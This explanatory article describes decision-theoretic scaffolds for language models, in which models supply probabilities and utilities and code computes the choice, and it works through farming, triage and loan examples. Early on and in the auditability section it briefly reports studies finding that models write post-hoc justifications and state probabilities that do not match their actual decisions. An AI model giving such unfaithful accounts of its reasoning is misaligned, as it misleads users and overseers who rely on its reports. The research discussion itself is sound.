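# Decision-theoretic scaffolds for language models: explicit probabilities, utilities and expected utility as a way to make choices auditable

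## What is a decision-theoretic scaffold, and what does it take from decision theory?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The text a person supplies, including the question and any background, is called the prompt. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People now ask these models which crop to plant, which share to buy, or whether a patient needs another test. When asked "which should I choose?", a model returns a recommendation and a justification, but nothing in that procedure ensures that the justification reflects how the model reached the recommendation. It may do so, or it may be plausible text that the model would have written just as readily to support a different recommendation.

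A scaffold is a fixed sequence of prompts and calculations around a language model. In a decision-theoretic scaffold, the model outputs numbers for how likely the relevant outcomes are and how good each would be, and a separate calculation uses those numbers to make a choice. The word comes from *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), in which a model follows "the scaffolding of classical decision theory".

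Experiments support the worry about justifications. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, examined the internal activity of five small models as they answered two-way questions about sports, social conduct, anachronisms and logic. A simple statistical probe could predict the final answer from the activity just before the first word of reasoning, usually scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers pushed the activity towards the opposite answer, the models often switched, and the written reasoning sometimes changed to match. One chain of thought supported its wrong answer with the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Prediction was weaker on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), the task where written reasoning helped accuracy most, so there the answer seems to form partly during the reasoning.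 The largest model had nine billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the finding may not carry over to the systems people use. Still, it is a reason not to treat a fluent justification as a record of the decision.

### The expected-utility formula

Decision theory studies how choices should fit with beliefs and preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) summarises the standard rule as preferring the option with the greatest expected value, where "value" means value as the decision-maker judges it.

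To apply the rule one needs a small vocabulary. An action is one of the options open to the decision-maker. A state is a way the unknown facts could turn out that affects how good an action is. A utility function gives a number to each pair of action and state, higher for outcomes that the decision-maker prefers. The expected utility of an action is its average utility over the states, with each state weighted by its probability:

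EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(s, a), summed over all states s

The states must exclude one another and cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to one. The rule selects the action with the highest score.

Liu and colleagues use a farmer's choice of crop as their running example, and a simplified version with invented numbers is enough to show the arithmetic. The farmer can plant avocados or pears. Avocados yield a lot in a normal year and little in a drought, while pears have a moderate yield in both. For now, the utility of a harvest is its yield.

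| | Drought (30%) | No drought (70%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocados | 20 | 100 | 76 |
| Pears | 60 | 70 | 67 |

The avocado score is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76, and the pear score is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 70 = 67, so the calculation selects avocados.

The table also shows how wrong the forecast would have to be before the choice changed. If p is the probability of drought, avocados score 100 − 80p and pears score 70 − 10p. The two are equal when p is 3/7, about 43%. Avocados are the better choice below that figure and pears above it. If the yields are right, someone checking the recommendation therefore only needs to judge whether the chance of drought is above 43%, and doesn't have to settle whether it is 25%, 30% or 35%.

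The same person can test the yields. If avocados would produce nothing in a drought, instead of 20, the switch point drops to one third. At a 30% chance of drought, avocados still win by 70 to 67, but the forecast can now be off by only about 3 percentage points, instead of about 13, before the choice changes. A paragraph on climate risk and the avocado market would not have given the checker these margins.

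### The threshold rule

Every choice between two actions that turns on a single yes-or-no fact has the same structure, provided that each action is the better one in one of the two cases. Suppose that the decision is whether to act on a possible problem: issue a storm warning, say, or send a patient for more tests. Acting when there is no problem is a false alarm (a false positive) and costs c_FP. Failing to act when there is one is a miss (a false negative) and costs c_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the problem has probability p, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP and not acting has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Acting is cheaper when

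(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

This rule also gives the farmer's switch point. Planting pears amounts to acting on a drought warning. A false alarm means losing 30 (100 − 70) in a normal year, and a miss means losing 40 (60 − 20) in a drought. The threshold is 30 / (30 + 40), which is 3/7 again.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, build their test problems on this rule, including problems about hail warnings and the escalation of patients with possible respiratory infections. They make the two costs sum to ten and vary the split, which gives nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose a patient has a 30% probability of infection. If a false alarm costs 2 and a miss costs 8, the threshold is 0.2 and the doctor sends the patient for further evaluation. If the costs are swapped,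 the threshold is 0.8 and the doctor does not, even though the probability of infection is still 30%. If the doctor may also defer the decision, there are two thresholds, and deferring is best when the probability falls between them.

A choice alone does not reveal the probabilities and utilities behind it. A doctor who escalates may think infection is 30% likely and be most worried about missing it, or may think it is 90% likely and be reluctant to raise false alarms. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the same point about language models. Different combinations of probabilities and losses can lead to the same choice, so nobody can infer a model's priorities from its choices without also knowing its beliefs. This is the practical reason for a scaffold to have the model state its probabilities and utilities separately.

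### What von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage proved

Two mid-twentieth-century theorems provide most of the justification for ranking actions by expected utility and for separating beliefs from preferences.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with known probabilities. They imposed four conditions on these preferences. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third prize does not reverse the preference between them. They proved that an agent's preferences meet these four conditions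 if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which also differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

A scaffold therefore needs more than a ranking of outcomes to calculate expected utility. In the farmer's table, the best outcome is avocados in a normal year, with a utility of 100 against 70 for pears. If the 100 is changed to 72, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the expected utility of avocados becomes 56.4 and pears become the better choice. Averaging utilities makes sense only if the sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter, and in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction those gaps come from the agent's attitude to gambles.

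The other consequence is that utility need not equal yield, or money. Suppose the farmer compares a certain harvest of 60 with a gamble between 100 and 20, and finds them equally good only when the chance of 100 reaches 70%. On a scale where a harvest of 20 has utility 0 and a harvest of 100 has utility 1, the harvest of 60 has utility 0.7, although 60 is halfway between 20 and 100. If the same method puts a harvest of 70 at 0.8, then at the same 30% chance of drought avocados score 0.7 and pears 0.77. This more cautious farmer should plant pears whenever the chance of drought is above about 22%.

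In 1954, Leonard Savage addressed the harder case of events such as a drought, whose probabilities are not given in advance as a lottery's are. He described an action as a function from states to outcomes. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella yields a miserable stroll if it rains and a comfortable one if it does not. His axioms constrain only the agent's preferences among such actions. From them he proved that the agent's beliefs about the states correspond to exactly one probability function, that her desires correspond to a utility function (again unique except for its zero and unit), and that she ranks actions by the expected utility calculated from these two functions.

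That result justifies keeping beliefs separate from preferences. Beliefs are about states and preferences are about outcomes, and an agent can revise either without changing the other. A new forecast, for example, changes the 30% but not the harvest figures. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division as one between an agent's model of the world (its descriptive side) and its utilities (its evaluative side).

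The theorem justifies expected utility only under certain conditions, and a scaffold can violate them. One is that the value of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome "I drink lemonade" has to include the weather. A scaffold that scores each action together with a state does this. But the fix creates a problem, because the theorem also requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including the nonsensical action that delivers "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold weekend.

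A more practical condition is that the action must not affect how likely the states are. In the encyclopedia's example, a smoker deciding whether to quit treats her length of life as a state. Quitting changes her chance of living past eighty, so a single probability for that state cannot be used for both options. The farmer's drought meets the condition, since the choice of crop doesn't affect rainfall. "The harvest fails" would not, because it can depend on the crop, and a language model asked to list uncertain factors could easily propose a state like it. Richard Jeffrey's alternative theory avoids the difficulty by using probabilities conditional on the action, but his axioms no longer single out one probability function.

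The theorems don't guarantee that the probabilities are accurate. They start from an agent whose preferences are already coherent, whereas a scaffold starts from the numbers and computes a preference. Since von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is an "if and only if", any utilities, even absurd ones, will produce a coherent ranking of lotteries. Had the model put the chance of drought at 3%, the resulting plan would have been just as consistent. The theorems also don't establish that a language model is such an agent, though there is some evidence of a rough fit. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment on contracts in which models' choices came close to maximising a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, given the models' own estimates of their chances of success. Critics also dispute the axioms, especially independence.

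### Three senses of "auditable"

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models see limited use in high-stakes decisions because the people affected cannot reliably verify, audit or intervene in what the model does, and so do not trust it. Scaffolds are meant to help with this. Liu and colleagues use "human auditability" to mean the ability to explain a decision and verify its quality, which covers several claims of very different strength.

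The most modest claim is that anyone can replay the calculation. A second person given the table and the 30% must also get 76 and 67, and would notice the error if the record showed avocados at 67. An expected-utility scaffold that stores its inputs can be replayed almost by definition, while a chain of thought usually cannot, because no fixed rule leads from its sentences to its conclusion.

A stronger claim is that a person can inspect and contest each input. If the farmer knows that her soil holds water well and that pears would yield 65 in a drought, she can change that one cell and see the effect. A different design by He and colleagues is meant to give similar control by turning a model's judgements into the adjustable weights of a small statistical formula. In their loan example, setting the weight on credit history to zero raises the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. Telling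 the model in the prompt to ignore credit history does not guarantee that it stops influencing the answer. But access to an input does not make a person competent to judge it, and a farmer can dispute a pear yield more easily than a probability of drought.

The most demanding claim is that the inputs are faithful to what the model used, or would have used if it had chosen by itself. A model might report a 30% chance of drought yet recommend pears when asked directly, with the same yields and goal. Either it has failed to work out what its own number implies, or the number is not the belief behind its recommendation. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, warn that a stated probability may be text unconnected to any decision the model makes. In their clinical diagnosis tasks, the models' actions carried information about the patient that the stated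 probabilities lacked, although the gap was small for the strongest models. Sun and colleagues likewise do not assume that a reported probability is the model's true belief.

A scaffold computes its choice from the written numbers, so the two always agree. But the numbers may not reflect everything else the model took from the prompt. Suppose the farmer's background notes mention a plan to ration irrigation water next summer, but the model's list of states contains only drought and no drought. The replay will succeed and the 30% may withstand every challenge, but the farmer may still plant the wrong crop because the calculation ignores rationing.

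## How does a full scaffold turn a written problem into a computed choice?

The farmer's table already contained the states, probabilities and yields. A person with a real problem usually has only a description, which a scaffold must first turn into numbers. DeLLMa (Decision-making Large Language Model assistant) is the best-specified procedure for doing this. The language model identifies the unknown facts that matter, rates how likely their possible values are, and ranks combinations of actions and states. Ordinary code then converts the ratings into probabilities and the rankings into utilities, and selects the action with the highest expected utility.

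### The input

A DeLLMa prompt consists of a goal, a list of actions, and a context, which may be pages from a report or a table of past data written out as text. In the agricultural problems that Liu and colleagues built, a farmer in California wants to make the most money from ten acres. Each action is to plant all ten acres with one of up to seven fruits. The context comes from a September 2021 US Department of Agriculture report on fruit markets, together with California's average yields and prices. Apples yield 19,000 pounds an acre at $0.244 a pound, or $4,636 an acre. Avocados yield 2.87 tons an acre at $2,430 a ton, or about $6,974 an acre. These figures are for the current year, but the farmer has to choose for the next one.

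The report is 8,721 words long. Before the first step, a model condenses it to fewer than 700 words, and the researchers proofread the result for factual errors. Choosing what to keep is already a judgement about what matters. Anything the summary leaves out can affect the later steps only if the model learned it in training.

### Steps 1 and 2: from words to probabilities

Step 1 breaks the unknown future into factors, such as the climate or the price of avocados, and gives each factor a few possible values. A state consists of one value for every factor, so k factors with ℓ values each give ℓ^k states.

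In the general method the model names the factors, but the prompt that Liu and colleagues print for the fruit problems already lists sixteen: climate, supply-chain disruption, and the change in price and in yield for each of the seven fruits. The model only has to give three values for each factor and rate them, all in a single reply. Sixteen factors with three values each make 3^16 states, or about 43 million. A choice between only apples and avocados needs six of the factors, which make 729 states.

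The list limits what the calculation can take into account. When GPT-4, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, summarised the report, it also named the five most important influences on the market. Only two of these, climate and supply chains, are among the sixteen factors. The other three, demand, pests and consumer tastes, can affect the result only through a price or a yield. According to the summary, water restrictions have also reduced California's avocado harvest, but the list has no factor for them either.

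In step 2 the model rates each value with one of six phrases: "very likely", "likely", "somewhat likely", "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". A fixed table converts these phrases into numbers, from 6 for "very likely" down to 1 for "very unlikely". The code then divides each number by the total for its factor, so that the probabilities add up to one. In the printed example, GPT-4 rated continued drought "very likely", a mild improvement "somewhat likely" and a significant improvement "unlikely". These ratings convert to 6, 4 and 2, which give probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. The table's numbers come from the first version of the paper, from February 2024. The version published in 2025 mentions such a table but does not print it.

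A reader of the ratings might not expect the probabilities they produce. "Very likely" comes out at 50% here. With three values per factor, no value can have a probability above 75% (6 out of 6 + 1 + 1) or below about 8% (1 out of 1 + 6 + 6), however sure the model is. Only the relative ratings count, so three values get one third each whether they are all "likely" or all "very unlikely". The probabilities also depend on the table. If "very likely" stood for 90 and "unlikely" for 10, a factor with just those two ratings would split 90 to 10, instead of 75 to 25 as it does under the current table.

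The code multiplies the probabilities of a state's values to get the probability of the whole state. This treats the factors as independent, so a drought, for example, is assumed not to affect the avocado harvest. Liu and colleagues assume independence to keep the computation simple.

This small example covers all four steps, using the published table and invented ratings. The farmer chooses between avocados and pears, and there are two factors with two values each.

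| Factor | Value | Rating | Number | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Normal | Very likely | 6 | 75% |
| Weather | Drought | Unlikely | 2 | 25% |
| Fruit prices | Steady | Somewhat likely | 4 | 67% |
| Fruit prices | Falling | Unlikely | 2 | 33% |

Multiplying the weather and price probabilities gives the probability of each of the four states. Normal weather with steady prices has probability 1/2, normal weather with falling prices 1/4, drought with steady prices 1/6, and drought with falling prices 1/12.

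### Step 3: from rankings to utilities

The code could score every state if there were only four, but scoring 729 would be laborious and scoring 43 million is impossible. DeLLMa therefore draws states at random, according to their probabilities, and combines them with actions to form state-action pairs, such as "plant avocados, and there is a drought with steady prices". The model then ranks these pairs from best to worst for the farmer's goal, without giving them numerical scores.

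Suppose the code draws four states in the small example: normal weather with steady prices twice, normal weather with falling prices once, and drought with steady prices once. Pairing each state with both crops gives eight pairs, six of them different. DeLLMa would list the repeated state as separate pairs, but the example scores it once and counts it twice. Suppose also that the model ranks the six pairs as in the table below. The last column shows the utilities from the next calculation.

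| Rank | Action | State | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avocados | Normal, steady prices (drawn twice) | 1.12 |
| 2 | Avocados | Normal, falling prices | 0.66 |
| 3 | Pears | Normal, steady prices (drawn twice) | 0.22 |
| 4 | Pears | Drought, steady prices | −0.22 |
| 5 | Pears | Normal, falling prices | −0.66 |
| 6 | Avocados | Drought, steady prices | −1.12 |

DeLLMa's code first splits the ranking into comparisons between two pairs at a time, in one of two ways. Rank2Pairs treats every pair as beating every pair below it, so a ranking of b pairs yields b(b − 1)/2 comparisons, or fifteen in the example. One-vs-All records only that the top pair beats each of the others, which yields b − 1 comparisons, or five. One-vs-All may be better when the model can pick out the best pair but cannot reliably order the poor ones.

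A Bradley–Terry model then turns the comparisons into scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this statistical model in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. It gives each item i a score u_i and assumes that the probability of i beating j depends on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_i) + exp(u_j))

Two items with equal scores each win half the time. An item that scores 1 point higher wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. It is less clear whether the scores qualify as utilities in other respects.

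In the example, the top pair wins all of its comparisons, so raising its score always makes the data more probable, and the best-fitting score is infinite. The same happens in a full run whenever a pair comes first in every batch that contains it. The code therefore needs a rule to keep the scores finite. The small example subtracts half the square of each score from the logarithm of the probability, which pulls the scores towards zero and gives the figures in the table. Liu and colleagues name the Bradley–Terry model in the paper but don't print the formula or a rule for this case, so anyone reproducing the fit would have to look in their code.

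### Step 4: averaging

The last step involves no language model. For each action, the code averages the scores over the N sampled states:

EU(a) ≈ (1/N) × Σ U(s, a), summed over the sampled states s

The formula contains no probabilities because likely states already appear more often in the sample. In the example, normal weather with steady prices makes up two of the four samples. Avocados score (2 × 1.12 + 0.66 − 1.12) / 4 = 0.445 and pears score (2 × 0.22 − 0.66 − 0.22) / 4 = −0.11, so the code selects avocados.

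As with the farmer's original table, a checker can change an input and see what happens. Suppose the model had ranked avocados with falling prices fourth, below pears in a normal year and pears in a drought, both with steady prices. The averages would then be 0.225 for avocados and 0.22 for pears, nearly a tie. Under One-vs-All, the original ranking gives 0.43 for avocados and −0.22 for pears, so avocados still win. But the five lower pairs now all have the same score, so the result no longer reflects the model's assessment that pears withstand a drought better than avocados.

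Sampling can also leave a state out. The combination of drought and falling prices has a probability of 1/12, but none of the four draws produced it, so it had no influence on the choice. With 64 draws, the chance of missing such a state falls to about 0.4%, but a state with a probability of 1% would still be absent from about half of all samples.

### Why every action faces the same states

DeLLMa draws one set of states and pairs every action with each state in it, which Liu and colleagues call variance reduction. An unusually dry sample is then equally dry for both crops. If the code drew a separate set for each action, avocados might get mostly normal years and pears mostly droughts, and avocados would look better partly by luck.

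In the farmer's table from the previous section, avocados beat pears by 30 in a normal year and lose by 40 in a drought, and the probability of drought is 30%. If those utilities are exactly right and only the sampling is random, the variance of the estimated gap is about a quarter lower with shared states than with separate ones. The benefit grows when the actions respond to the unknown facts in similar ways. If drought harmed one crop and helped the other, shared states would make the estimate noisier.

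The number of sampled states also affects the choice. This calculation selects pears only when more than 3/7 of the states are droughts, which happens in about 18% of sets of 16 shared states and fewer than 2% of sets of 64. Liu and colleagues use 64 states per action in their main experiments and report that accuracy rose with the number of states.

The two full variants are DeLLMa-Pairs, which uses Rank2Pairs, and DeLLMa-Top1, which uses One-vs-All. A third variant, DeLLMa-Naive, takes less computation. It draws separate states for each action and has the model rank 50 state-action pairs in a single batch, however many actions there are, so seven actions get about seven states each. The limit is 50 because, according to an earlier version of the paper, that was the longest list for which Liu and colleagues saw plausible rankings without obvious hallucinations.

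### What the model reads when it ranks

Savage's theorem keeps beliefs about states separate from preferences over outcomes. DeLLMa's ranking prompt partly mixes them, because it repeats the likelihood ratings from step 2 above the list of pairs. The model can therefore consider likelihood when it should be comparing only outcomes, and GPT-4's explanations suggest that it did. In a choice between apples and grapefruit, it put one pair at the top partly "because it occurs under a continued drought (which is very likely)". Likely states already appear more often in the sample, so if they also rank higher, their likelihood counts twice. Since every action faces the same states, this double counting may raise all the actions' scores about equally and leave the choice unchanged, but the procedure does not guarantee that.

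In another explanation, for a choice between planting lemons and pears, GPT-4's top-ranked outcome was planting pears in a state where lemon prices fall, and it cited that fall as a reason. But the utility of planting pears in a given state should depend on what the pears earn, while what lemons would have earned should count toward the utility of planting lemons in that state.

The model writes an explanation with each ranking, but the code ignores it, and the computed choice depends only on the order of the pairs. A reader who relied on the explanations could misunderstand why the model ranked the pairs as it did. In a choice between avocados and grapes, the explanation for the top pair cites an increase in the avocado yield, although the state specifies a decrease. The next sentence of the same explanation mentions the decrease.

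### How large the record is, and who supplied what

The largest of the 120 fruit problems includes all seven fruits. With 64 states for each fruit, it has 448 state-action pairs, too many for the model to rank in one list. The code shuffles the pairs and sends them to the model in batches of 32. In the fruit problems, consecutive batches share a quarter of their pairs, so each batch starts 24 pairs after the one before. Ranking all 448 pairs therefore takes 19 calls, and the last batch has only 16 pairs.

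Under Rank2Pairs, a full batch yields 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 comparisons and the whole run yields 9,048. Under One-vs-All, the whole run yields 573. The 448 pairs allow 100,128 possible comparisons, so even Rank2Pairs makes fewer than 9% of them directly. The rest depend on the shared pairs, which link the scores of one batch to those of the next. A larger overlap gives finer distinctions but requires more calls. Liu and colleagues set the overlap to 50% in their stock-picking problems, where seven shares would then need 28 calls.

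For a problem with four fruits, Liu and colleagues report 10 calls and about 42 times as much prompt text as asking the model directly. The same arithmetic gives 11 calls. Their count seems to leave out the call that produces the forecast, since they list DeLLMa-Naive with a single call.

The table below divides the seven-fruit run into what the model contributes and what the code does.

| Stage | The model's judgement | Calculation or random draw |
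|---|---|---|
| Summary | What to keep from the report | None |
| 1. Factors | Three values for each of 16 factors | None |
| 2. Probabilities | 48 likelihood ratings | Conversion to numbers, division by the total, multiplication |
| 3. Utilities | 19 rankings | Drawing 64 states, pairing, shuffling, batching, fitting 448 scores |
| 4. Choice | None | Seven averages and the selection of the largest |

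The researchers themselves chose the sixteen factors in the printed prompt, the 6-to-1 table, the number of states, the overlap, and whether to use Rank2Pairs or One-vs-All. These choices can change which crop the scaffold selects, even though they are not judgements about this particular farm.

To replay the calculation, a second person needs the ratings, the conversion table, the sampled states, the batches with their rankings, and the fitting rule. They need the saved states and rankings because a new random draw would produce different states, and the model would have to rank new pairs. With these records, a computer can quickly check the arithmetic, but checking the judgements means reading 48 ratings and 19 ranked lists, in which each pair comes with the values of up to sixteen factors.

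Liu and colleagues also tested a method without the calculation, in which the model lists the unknown factors, rates their likelihoods, and then makes a decision. In the printed example, GPT-4 rated higher labour costs "very likely" and stronger demand for both fruits "likely", and recommended avocados over apples. A reader can dispute those ratings, but no formula connects them to the recommendation.

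## What other ways are there to divide the work between the model and the calculation?

In DeLLMa the language model supplies ratings and rankings, and code turns them into probabilities, utilities and a choice. Other designs differ in whether the record contains explicit probabilities, whether it contains an explicit utility, and whether code or the model does the arithmetic. A person checking the result needs the probabilities to work out a switch point like the farmer's 43%, and the utility to tell what goal the choice serves. If the model did the arithmetic, she also has to redo it.

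### Drawing the decision as a graph

Some of these designs start from an influence diagram, a graph with a node for each decision, uncertain quantity and goal, and arrows for the dependence between them. According to *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (2013, online copy of a 1980s paper), Miller, Merkofer and Howard developed them as a computer modelling tool in 1976, and Howard and Matheson extended them in 1981. *DAVID* (2013, also from the 1980s) uses rectangles for decisions, ovals for chance quantities, and a rounded rectangle for the value to maximise.

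In the farmer's problem, the crop is a rectangle, drought is an oval and the harvest is a rounded rectangle. Arrows run from the crop and drought to the harvest, because both affect it. There is no arrow from the crop to drought, on the assumption that her choice does not change the weather. An oval for "the harvest fails" would need an arrow from the crop, and the calculation would need a separate probability of failure for each fruit.

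An arrow from drought to the crop would mean that the farmer learns whether there will be a drought before she plants. *DAVID* uses such an arrow to calculate the value of knowing how much oil a site holds before drilling. With this knowledge, the farmer plants pears if there will be a drought and avocados otherwise, and her expected utility is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100 = 88, compared with 76 for always planting avocados. A perfect forecast is therefore worth 12 units of harvest to her.

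Drawing the diagram takes skill, and researchers tried to automate it long before language models existed. *Graph-Grammar Assistance for Automated Generation of Influence Diagrams* (2013), another older paper that went online later, describes a program that built diagrams for medical decisions from an unordered list of the user's concerns. The program relied on standard medical terms, each with a typical place in a diagram. Analysts still had to supply the probabilities and utilities.

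*LAMDA*, published in *Decision Analysis*, describes a workflow in which a language model drafts the elements of an influence diagram from ordinary text. A verification step looks for problems, the model regenerates the parts that fail, and people then review and refine the result. The researchers tested the workflow on a data set of typical decision problems under risk. They report that it identified the key factors and relationships and led to better decisions than language models made alone or with a chain of thought. Since they built the data set themselves, we don't yet know how well the workflow would do on problems that other people pose.

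They then used an extension of *LAMDA* that combines opinions from several sources to analyse group discussions among disease-control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. This tests the workflow on realistic, disorganised text. But a hypothetical pandemic has no observable outcome, so the exercise can't establish that the resulting decisions were good.

Automatic verification also has a limit. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a model builds a diagram of its task by calling software functions, and it must call a validation function before it submits the result. Because the aim is to make the model's actions safer, the prompt also draws its attention to risks such as illegal or biased actions. Software can detect a malformed diagram, such as one whose arrows form a loop, but it can't detect that the farmer's diagram lacks a node for water rationing, which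 is why the human review in *LAMDA* matters.

### Writing the goal as a formula

In *UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026), a person writes the utility as a formula and the model estimates its terms. The paper gives the example of a trading agent told to maximise profit at a "medium" level of risk. The model has to guess what "medium" means, whereas a formula can specify the trade-off between profit and risk.

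The influence diagram behind UtilityMax has one decision, which is the model's answer. Uncertain quantities depend on that answer, and the utility depends on those quantities. The probabilities are therefore conditional on the action, as in Jeffrey's theory, so a state such as "the harvest fails" causes no difficulty. The formula must have this form:

EU(a) = Σ (E[f₁(X₁) | a] × E[f₂(X₂) | a] × …), summed over the terms of the utility

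Here E[f(X) | a] is the average value of some function of the quantity X if the answer is a. The model estimates these averages one at a time, multiplies them within each term and adds up the terms. Marom's experiment uses a single term. A user wants films that are both comedies and romances, and the score of film a is

E[rating | a] × P(comedy | a) × P(romance | a).

The model sees the titles and the user's earlier ratings, but no genre labels, so it has to estimate all three quantities.

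Multiplication works like "and", and addition like "or". The difference shows up with two invented films:

| Film | Expected rating | Comedy | Romance | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 5.6 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.24 | 5.1 |

Multiplying the terms favors B, because A is probably not a romance, while adding them favors A, whose high rating outweighs the likely genre mismatch. The ranking by sum also depends on the units. Dividing the ratings by five changes the totals to 2.0 for A and 2.3 for B, so B ranks first. The same change shrinks both products in proportion and doesn't affect their order. Anyone who adds the terms must therefore decide how much weight to give each one.

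Most goals need both multiplication and addition. Marom suggests splitting a goal into separate conditions and classifying each as a gate or a quality contributor. A condition is a gate if failing it completely would rule out an option that did well on everything else. Otherwise, it is a quality contributor. The formula multiplies the product of the gates by the sum of the quality contributors.

For the farmer, enough water to keep the trees alive could be a gate, and good prices and low labour costs could be quality contributors. Suppose avocados have a 40% chance of enough water and score 0.9 for prices and 0.8 for labour costs, while pears have a 95% chance and score 0.6 and 0.5. Avocados get 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.68 and pears get 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 1.045, so pears rank higher even though they score lower on both qualities.

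An uncertain gate lowers an option's score but doesn't rule the option out. If the chance of enough water for avocados rose to 65%, avocados would rank first with a score of 1.105, even though the trees would still have about a one-in-three chance of dying. The formula also gives failure a value of zero, although dead trees would cost the farmer money. Marom's rules allow a negative term for such a loss, but the person writing the formula has to think to include it.

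Multiplying the estimates also assumes that the quantities are independent once the answer is fixed. Suppose the model thinks, from its title, that a film is equally likely to be a romantic comedy or a thriller. The probabilities of comedy and of romance are then both 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%, but the chance that the film is both is 50%. Marom also describes a version in which the model estimates each condition assuming that the earlier conditions it depends on hold. If the second estimate were the chance of romance given that the film is a comedy, it would be 100%, and the product would be the correct 50%.

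The wording of each quantity matters too. Marom recommends using observable events, such as "the user opens the app at least three times in the next week" rather than "the user is happy with the product", arguing that training text describes observable events more consistently. An auditor can also check later whether the event happened. But the event can happen without the original goal being met, since someone may open an app three times because it keeps crashing.

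UtilityMax does not separate the calculation from the model. A single prompt instructs the model to propose candidate answers, estimate the terms in the formula, compute each candidate's score and return the best one. The template does not require the model to show its estimates, so the user may see only the formula and the chosen answer. She can check the goal, which she wrote, but may be unable to check the probabilities or the arithmetic.

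### Scoring options without listing states

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares options by their attributes, without using states of the world. A model reads a description, lists the options and relevant attributes, and fills in a table. It then gives each attribute a weight between 0 and 1 according to its importance for the goal, and a cut-off removes attributes with low weights. An option's score is the weighted sum of its remaining attributes, subject to constraints such as "only one patient can be saved". In the medical tasks, the user sets the goal by instructing the model to show, for example, high fairness or low risk aversion.

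In one printed example, a paramedic at the site of a bombing can save only one of two people. A young woman has severe fractures and may die even with treatment. The suspected bomber has stopped breathing but would probably recover. The instruction is to show high utilitarianism, which here means maximising the number of lives saved. The model produces this calculation, with weights first and scores second:

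| Patient | Medical condition | Survival probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.85 × 0.1 | 0.625 |
| Bomber | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 1.62 |

The model recommends treating the bomber. A reader can see what determined the result and spot two faults. One is that survival has a weight of 0.85 for the woman and 0.9 for the bomber, although its importance should not depend on the patient. This is harmless here, because a weight of 0.85 for both would still give the bomber 1.575.

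The other, more serious fault is that the formula adds the survival score. It should multiply by that score, so that a patient with no chance of survival scores zero. As written, a patient as critically ill as the bomber but with no chance of survival would score 0.81 and take priority over the woman, who might live.

The total that Chen and colleagues call an expected utility is not calculated over a set of mutually exclusive states whose probabilities add up to one. They prompt the model to give relative scores for how well an attribute fits the goal, so even the 0.1 for the woman's survival is the model's score for a "low" chance, not a forecast that one such patient in ten would live. A checker can change that score and recompute the total, but she can't compare the score with medical statistics.

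The cut-off has a large effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues set it at 0.3 for the medical tasks, and for the farming problems they kept the three strongest factors for each fruit. When they moved the medical cut-off to 0.1 or 0.5 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, average accuracy fell from about 79% to about 60%. Three annotators who reviewed 80 cases found the scoring and filtering step the least accurate.

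In the medical task, the final prompt tells the model to "plug scores into the formula" and choose the highest, so the model does the arithmetic. In one printed failure, it correctly calculated 1.26 for the first strategy and 1.17 for the second, then declared the second optimal. A line of code that picked the highest score would have prevented this mistake, though the written scores let a reader catch it.

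### Fitting a formula to the model's judgements

IDEA, the method with adjustable weights from He and colleagues' loan example, uses the model's judgements to build a formula that code then applies. It breaks a question into yes-or-no factors. For a loan, these might be whether the applicant has stable employment and whether she has a good credit history. If f stands for one combination of answers, the probability of an outcome is

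P(outcome | query) = Σ P(outcome | f) × P(f | query), summed over all combinations f

Suppose an application confirms stable employment but omits the credit history, which has a 70% probability of being good. If the probability of approval is 80% with a good history and 40% without one, the overall probability of approval is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, or 68%. This calculation separates the general judgement about how the factors affect approval from the judgement about this applicant.

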